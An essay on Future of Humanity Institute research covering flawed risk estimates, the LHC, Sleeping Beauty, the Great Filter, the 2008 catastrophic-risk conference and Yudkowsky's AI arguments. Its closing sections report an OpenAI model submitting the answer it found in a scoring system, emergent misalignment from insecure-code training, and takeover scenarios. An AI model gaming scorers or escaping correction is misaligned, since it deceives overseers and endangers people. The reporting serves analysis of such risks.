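Kent's correction is a small example of a general problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, tried to measure. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster must happen either with A true or with A false, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes:

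P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

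An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the physics in 1954, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

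To show how common errors are, Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

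These rates come largely from medicine, and many of the errors were trivial, so they are a poor guide to how often a physicist's safety argument fails badly. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise rate. If arguments failed a hundred times less often than in the example, the true risk would still be about ten times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues argued that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they said, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

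### The Large Hadron Collider

Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on in 2008. CERN had asked five physicists to review the collider's safety. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth. This was equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about a hundred thousand times. Cosmic rays hitting all the stars in the visible universe had done the equivalent of running it about 10³¹ times.

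The comparison is imperfect, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues had three replies:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, although no experiment has detected that radiation directly.
- If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and billions would have built up inside them without any visible effect.
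- Even neutral ones would get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would also have eaten these stars, and they are still there.

This is a strong case, and Ord and colleagues praised its structure, because each reply covers the case where the previous one fails. The last reply also avoids the selection effect, since we could survive the loss of a distant white dwarf and notice it. The report's treatment of vacuum decay is weaker. Ellis and colleagues inferred from the universe's survival that cosmic rays cannot trigger it, but Tegmark and Bostrom had shown three years earlier that this inference is unsafe.

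Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the argument for the LHC's safety had to be. If the LHC destroyed the Earth, at least 6.5 billion people would die. Someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the physics would need the probability that the argument was flawed and disaster followed, P(X|not A)P(not A), to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report did not settle the question.

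They had some reason to be cautious about physicists' confidence. The RHIC report had put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, based on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent. RHIC had also run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article critical of CERN, the laboratory's previous safety report on the LHC, in 2003, had relied on evaporation to argue that black holes would be safe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) adds that physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster. It reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at FHI, but no human argument is reliable enough to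 support so small a number.

Still, 0.15 per cent may be too high. Most flaws in a safety argument don't make the world any less safe. For the LHC to destroy the Earth with a black hole, space would need extra dimensions of the right kind, and the black hole would have to be stable, neutral and fast-growing, yet of a kind that has not destroyed dense stars. The formula requires an estimate of how likely all this is, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. The LHC has since run for years without harm, although the reasoning about selection effects implies that this is weak evidence that it was safe. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) extended the analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

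### Sleeping Beauty

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit depends on reasoning from where and when we find ourselves. Philosophers disagree about the rules for such reasoning, and they test proposed rules on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They give her a drug that makes her forget waking, put her back to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she doesn't know which day it is. The puzzle is how confident she should be at that point that the coin lands heads.

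Adam Elga, an American philosopher, answered 1/3. Beauty could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations feel identical, so they should be equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails should also be equally likely, because nobody would have tossed the fair coin yet. Each of the three situations therefore has a probability of 1/3.

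David Lewis, another American philosopher, answered 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new when she wakes. He accepted that learning it was Monday should raise her confidence in heads to 2/3, because it rules out half of the tails cases and none of the heads cases.

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejected both views and proposed a hybrid.

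| View | Confidence in heads on waking | After learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bostrom's hybrid | 1/2 | 1/2 |

To argue against Elga, he imagined a case in which tails led to a million extra awakenings. On Elga's view, Beauty would then have to be almost certain on waking that the coin had landed tails, merely because tails would wake her more often. By similar reasoning, a philosopher could tell physicists that they need not test two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times more observers was a trillion times more likely to be true.

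He argued against Lewis by imagining that Beauty could bet on ten coin tosses. Ten heads would win her $1,000, while any other result would lose her $100,000 and lead to a million days of awakenings. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand. But if Beauty followed Lewis's method, learning that it was the first Monday would make her 99.8 per cent confident of ten heads, and she would take the bet.

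The hybrid avoids both results but seems to break conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. On waking, Beauty gives 1/2 to its being Monday after heads, and 1/4 each to Monday and Tuesday after tails. If she simply ruled out Tuesday when told it is Monday, heads would rise to 2/3, as Lewis said. Bostrom replied that she learns something slightly different. Before she hears the day, "it is Monday" means that she is a Monday version of herself who doesn't know the day. Afterwards she is a version who does know, and there is exactly one of those whichever way the coin lands, so she should give heads and tails 1/2 each.

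This may abandon conditionalization rather than save it. The LessWrong post *Sleeping beauty should remain pure* objects that, in the version with a million awakenings, Beauty rules out 99.9999 per cent of the situations she could have been in under tails, yet becomes no less confident of tails.

The best-known objection to "double-halfers", who answer 1/2 both times, comes from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. He added a second coin toss on Tuesday, which happens whatever the result of the first and affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, she has to judge how likely *today's* coin is to land heads. On Bostrom's figures, heads and Monday contributes 1/2, tails and Monday contributes nothing, and tails and Tuesday contributes half of 1/4, for a total of 5/8. Beauty would therefore have to think that a fair coin was more likely to land heads than tails, even if she was about to toss it herself.

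The philosopher Joel Pust replied that people who answer 1/3 face a similar conflict, because two equally natural ways of applying the known chances give different results for today's coin. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, responded that those who answer 1/3 can explain which way is wrong. Being awake is evidence about Monday's coin, since heads would have left Beauty asleep on Tuesday, but not about today's. Double-halfers have to say the reverse and have no comparable explanation.

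Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) describes another problem for a rule that gives 1/2 both times. Beauty wakes on both days and sees a different fair coin each day. Whatever she sees, the rule gives a probability of only 1/3 that the two coins match, although it should obviously be 1/2. These objections count heavily against the hybrid, but they don't settle the original puzzle. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues that the answer depends on whether rationality requires people's beliefs to fit with their earlier ones. He favours 1/2 if it does and 1/3 if it doesn't.

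### The Great Filter

Selection effects also shape what we can learn from the absence of aliens. The observable universe contains around 10²² stars, many with planets much older than ours, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilization. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) argued that something must stop almost all lifeless matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. He credited Robin Hanson with a similar argument and with the name for this obstacle, the Great Filter.

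The filter could be behind us. Bostrom looked for steps in evolution that happened only once and took a very long time. Eyes and wings don't qualify because they evolved repeatedly. The origin of life is a good candidate, and so is the step from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years. Life's origin on Earth doesn't show that life arises easily, since every observer comes from a planet where life arose.

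The filter could also be ahead of us, and something destroys nearly every civilization at about our stage. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not explain this, because some civilizations would escape them by luck. Bostrom thought the most likely cause was a technology that almost all advanced civilizations discover and that destroys almost all of them. He doubted that aliens were staying at home, because a single expansionist civilization could fill the galaxy. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could do it in a couple of million years.

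This is why he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets around one star, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, and the origin of life could not be the filter. The filter would then be more likely to lie at a later step, possibly one still ahead of us. Finding microbes would be bad news, but the filter might still lie between microbes and us. Finding a fossil of something like a vertebrate would be far worse, because it would rule out nearly all the earlier steps. *The dread planet* (Bostrom, 2008) made the same case in the *Boston Globe* on 25 May, the day NASA's Phoenix lander reached Mars.

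### A later answer from the institute

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, FHI researchers Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the lack of evidence for alien civilizations should not worry us much. They attributed the puzzle to the habit of multiplying single best guesses. Suppose that nine factors determine whether a star produces a civilization, and that each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

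Sandberg and colleagues used ranges meant to reflect real scientific uncertainty, and found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the lack of visible aliens into account raised the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on how strong that evidence is. The widest range by far was for the rate at which life originates, which they treated as uncertain by about 200 orders of magnitude. The width of that range was a judgement, but they still found about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy when they used only estimates from other scientists' papers.

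Because it is so uncertain how readily life begins, a rare origin of life is the most likely explanation for the lack of signs of alien civilizations. The filter is therefore probably behind us, and the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. This weakens the gloomy reading of *Where Are They?*, but its argument about Mars still holds. Finding life there that arose independently would remove much of the uncertainty about life's origin and make later steps a more likely explanation for the silence.

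Nobody has found such life, though there are now possible traces. In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had drilled a sample from Cheyava Falls, a rock in a dried-up river valley. The rock showed signs of ancient water, organic carbon and chemical reactions that could have fed microbes. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) describes it as one of the strongest potential signs of past life yet found on Mars, but not a detection of life. In June 2026 scientists reported hundreds of detections of organic material in two mudstones (Gohd, 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). Ordinary chemistry can also make such molecules, and Inyama (2026) reported in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples brought back to Earth could settle the question. Even proof of past life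 would support Bostrom's argument only if that life had begun independently of life on Earth, since meteorites carry rock between Earth and Mars and might once have carried microbes.

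## The 2008 conference, survey and book on global catastrophic risks

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg presented their argument about flawed safety calculations at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, which FHI held at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom thought it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of global catastrophic risks. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) divide its 21 lectures into four themes.

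- *Contexts* had nine lectures, mostly on how people think about disasters and how societies cope with them. The speakers included an insurance specialist, an ecologist and the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano.
- *Nature* had six, on asteroids, comets, exploding stars, the far future of the universe, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the misuse of biotechnology.
- *Hostile acts* had two, on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.
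- *Unintended consequences* had four, on AI, molecular manufacturing, climate change and errors in risk calculations.

AI had one lecture out of 21, a 50-minute talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Sunday morning. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit, also gave one of the *Contexts* lectures, on thinking rationally about the end of the world. The long list of topics covered on the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) page includes the insurance industry but not AI.

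### What the speakers said

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, covered the conference. He disclosed that FHI was paying his travel expenses and had put no conditions on his reporting. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* he described the opening evening, when Bostrom said the biggest risks were probably decades away, which left time to prepare. The keynote speaker, Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental campaigner and former British diplomat, warned of overpopulation, water shortages and the loss of species. Bailey was openly scornful and countered that countries usually cooperate over shared water instead of fighting for it.

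His closing dispatch, *The End of Humanity*, dealt mainly with weapons and new technology. Joseph Cirincione, who ran a foundation that supports nuclear disarmament, said that the world's nuclear arsenals had fallen from 65,000 weapons to 26,000. But the United States and Russia each kept roughly 2,000 ready to launch within about 15 minutes. In 1995 Russian officers had mistaken a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile and urged President Yeltsin to retaliate, but he declined.

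William Potter and Gary Ackerman, who studied nuclear terrorism, cited an estimate that 19 terrorists could build a crude bomb for about $6 million if they had 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Ackerman also mentioned an expert who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years at 50 per cent. No such attack has happened in the eighteen years since. This one outcome can't refute the forecast, but it suggests caution about the other estimates given that week.

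According to Bailey, the speakers on nuclear weapons accepted that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism would kill everyone, and only AI and molecular manufacturing threatened to do that. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, expected that within a couple of decades there would be desktop factories that could make almost any product, including weapons, but nobody is close to building one.

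Robin Hanson gave a mathematical reason to worry most about the largest disasters. For some kinds of disaster, the number of events that kill more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 0.5, events 100 times as deadly are 10 times as rare, so together they kill about 10 times as many people. When α is below 1, the few worst events account for most of the expected deaths.

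Hanson applied this to both wars and earthquakes. Sandberg, who summed up the week on his blog in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), thought earthquakes probably have an upper limit because they are local, while a war could in principle kill everyone. Hanson also suggested refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild society. Sandberg liked the idea but noted that refuges would have visible costs and would mostly do nothing visibly useful.

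Two speakers examined why predictions of catastrophe appeal to people. James Hughes, a bioethicist, compared predictions about technology with religious beliefs about the end of the world, which he thought made people too hopeful, too gloomy or too passive. Steve Rayner, who directed another of James Martin's institutes at Oxford, argued that modern warnings resemble old prophecies in calling for society to reform itself. This is a useful caution for a conference on catastrophe, but showing that a particular danger is unreal requires evidence about the danger itself, such as data on asteroids or viruses.

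### The policy workshop

On 21 July some of the speakers stayed on to meet British officials and investors. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) listed six recommendations to government. The participants wanted Britain to do more to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium, and to promote an international process for assessing biotechnologies that could help people make weapons. They also asked the government to plan for several catastrophes happening at once. None of the recommendations concerned AI, although Yudkowsky attended.

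John Tesh, of the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, described a National Risk Register that the government was about to publish, which looked five years ahead. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might be more than fifteen years away but still needed preparation now. Tesh replied that his office was free to consider longer periods, but that five years was enough to anticipate most common risks.

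### The survey

During the conference, participants filled in an informal questionnaire about the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
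| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The estimates for AI were unusual because the median chance that it would kill a billion people was the same as the median chance that it would kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median chance of killing a billion people was a hundred times the median chance of killing everyone. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

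The often-quoted 19 per cent figure is weak evidence about the real risk. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are more likely than others to think catastrophes probable, and most of these participants were not specialists in AI or nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant a zero chance. They also warned about unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen.

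The categories overlap too, since a nuclear war is also a war. The medians for individual causes also need not add up to the median for extinction overall. If three people each give a 9 per cent chance of extinction, but each attributes all of it to a different cause, the median for extinction is 9 per cent even though the median for every cause is zero.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on such risks. They found that 45 per cent relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. In surveys taken at conferences, participants have also been listening to one another, so their errors may not cancel out. Beard and colleagues recommended structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise.

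The Forecasting Research Institute tried something closer to this in 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes the results. They recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams over several months and revised their answers. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent.

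Both groups' estimates were well below the 19 per cent of 2008, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap between them. Despite the better design, neither group was good at predicting AI. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

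### The book

The conference also launched *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book of essays that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. It brought together about 25 experts on natural disasters, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. Other chapters covered insurance, public policy and errors of judgement.

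The editors counted an event as a global catastrophe if it caused roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review in *Risk Analysis*. They considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion too low and left the range in between vague. Global catastrophes are not rare by this standard. The Future of Humanity Institute listed the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in China, the 1918 influenza and both world wars among past examples, and Covid-19 has since met the standard too. The two thresholds are an odd match, though. The financial crisis that broke two months after the conference probably cost the world more than $10 trillion, but few people would class it with the Black Death.

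Bostrom argued at the conference that many global catastrophes would do their damage in the same way. A supervolcano, an asteroid or a nuclear war could each fill the sky with dust or smoke and cool the Earth. At the workshop he pointed out that food stockpiles would help in all these cases, as well as after a crop disease. Governments also have to compare risks to decide which to spend money on. These are good reasons to compare risks and plan for their shared effects. They give less support to studying prevention as a single field, because a telescope that finds asteroids doesn't help keep uranium from terrorists.

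### Yudkowsky on bias

Yudkowsky wrote two of the book's chapters. In the first, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he gave another reason for treating the risks together, which is that people make the same mistakes about all of them. A committee assessing a possible physics disaster should include someone who knows physics and someone who knows how often confident experts are wrong, ideally the same person.

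One of these mistakes is scope neglect, in which people hardly respond to the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky thought people picture a single bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel. He thought the same happens with human deaths, so a risk to 100 million people does not seem ten times worse than a risk to 10 million.

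The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the bird researchers had also described the numbers as shares of the whole bird population, from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Someone who paid attention to the shares could reasonably have seen little difference. But Yudkowsky also cited a study of chlorinated drinking water, in which people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk of death 600 times as great.

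The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that includes it. Business students about to fly to Bangkok would pay, on average, $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, although the last policy covered the most. Similarly, people may worry more about a vivid story of one country attacking with nanotechnology than about all possible attacks. Extinction could happen in many ways, so it is at least as likely as any single story of it, but the bare statement that it might happen somehow is much less gripping.

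As evidence of overconfidence, Yudkowsky cited a study in which people answered general knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, by giving a range they were 98 per cent sure contained the true figure. Of the 1,000 ranges, about 20 should have missed the true figure, but 426 did. Another group still missed 19 per cent of the time after training. Yudkowsky also criticised his own earlier estimate of a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, calling it "complete gibberish".

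He also warned that learning about biases can make people reason worse if they look for biases only in their opponents. He advised addressing an opponent's factual errors first and bringing in psychology afterwards, if at all.

### Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence

His other chapter was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The title reflected his view that a safe AI could help prevent the other disasters in the book. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

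He began with the habit of imagining AI as human. Old science fiction magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, which makes sense only if insects find women attractive. People make this mistake even when they know better. In one experiment, researchers told people about a supercomputer that monitored every square centimetre of the Earth at once. Many still described it as being in one place and doing one thing at a time when they retold stories about it or answered questions about them.

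Yudkowsky argued that evolution makes humans resemble one another in a way that machines need not. If a useful organ needed ten genes, and half the population had each gene, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. Complex organs can evolve only if nearly everyone in a species has the genes for them, so all human brains share the same basic design. Engineers don't face this limit, so two AIs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

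It follows that nobody can predict what AI in general will want. The fact that an AI could wipe us out or cure cancer doesn't show that it would try. Yudkowsky therefore thought the task was to build a particular AI whose aims its makers had good reason to trust, which he called Friendly AI. He thought an AI able to rewrite its own code would not necessarily abandon those aims. Someone who doesn't want to murder people would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder, and an AI could likewise have reason to protect its existing goals.

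Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. A philosophical failure is building the wrong thing, as communist programmers would have done if they had successfully built an AI to impose communism. In a technical failure, the AI doesn't do what its makers expect. His example of a technical failure was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to love people by rewarding them for producing human smiles. Yudkowsky thought a powerful machine trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. While it was weak, it might make people smile by helping them, so its makers would see nothing wrong until it was strong enough to produce smiles another way.

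### The intelligence explosion

This danger would be easier to manage if AI improved slowly, but Yudkowsky thought it might not. He relied on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. As *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines.

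Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. An AI might similarly improve little for years and then very quickly, once each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size. Speed would add to the effect, because an AI might think a million times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, he said at the conference.

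An AI that pulled ahead in this way could become a singleton whose aims nobody could correct, so its makers would have only one chance to get them right. It could kill people without hating them, because, as Yudkowsky wrote, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He also doubted that its makers could add safety at the last minute, since they might have built the AI with methods that make its aims impossible to inspect. He therefore wanted researchers to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone built a powerful AI. At the conference he recommended funding more mathematical research on it. Bailey called this "somewhat self-serving", since Yudkowsky's own institute did that research.

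Hanson raised a serious objection later in 2008, during a long exchange with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which are made by different people and soon spread. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many projects copying and trading with one another. Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet that difference put people on the Moon. If Hanson is right, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, and the claim that they get only one chance is much less convincing.

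Yudkowsky misjudged how people would build AI. Backpropagation trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce errors, and he compared the hope that this would make networks intelligent to alchemy. The most capable AI systems are now trained this way. But he also warned that researchers might build a powerful AI without understanding how it worked, which describes modern systems well.

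Technical failures have been common too. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that when it asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program faster, the model found the correct answer stored in the scoring system and submitted it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to write insecure code without telling users. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code.

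Other parts of his argument look weaker. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so they are far less alien than his comparison with a petunia suggests, and they usually understand what people mean by a vague request. AI now does much of the programming behind new AI systems, so the feedback that Good described has begun. But progress has so far taken years, and several companies have stayed close together, as Hanson expected. Neither man's view will be properly tested until AI can carry out the research without people.
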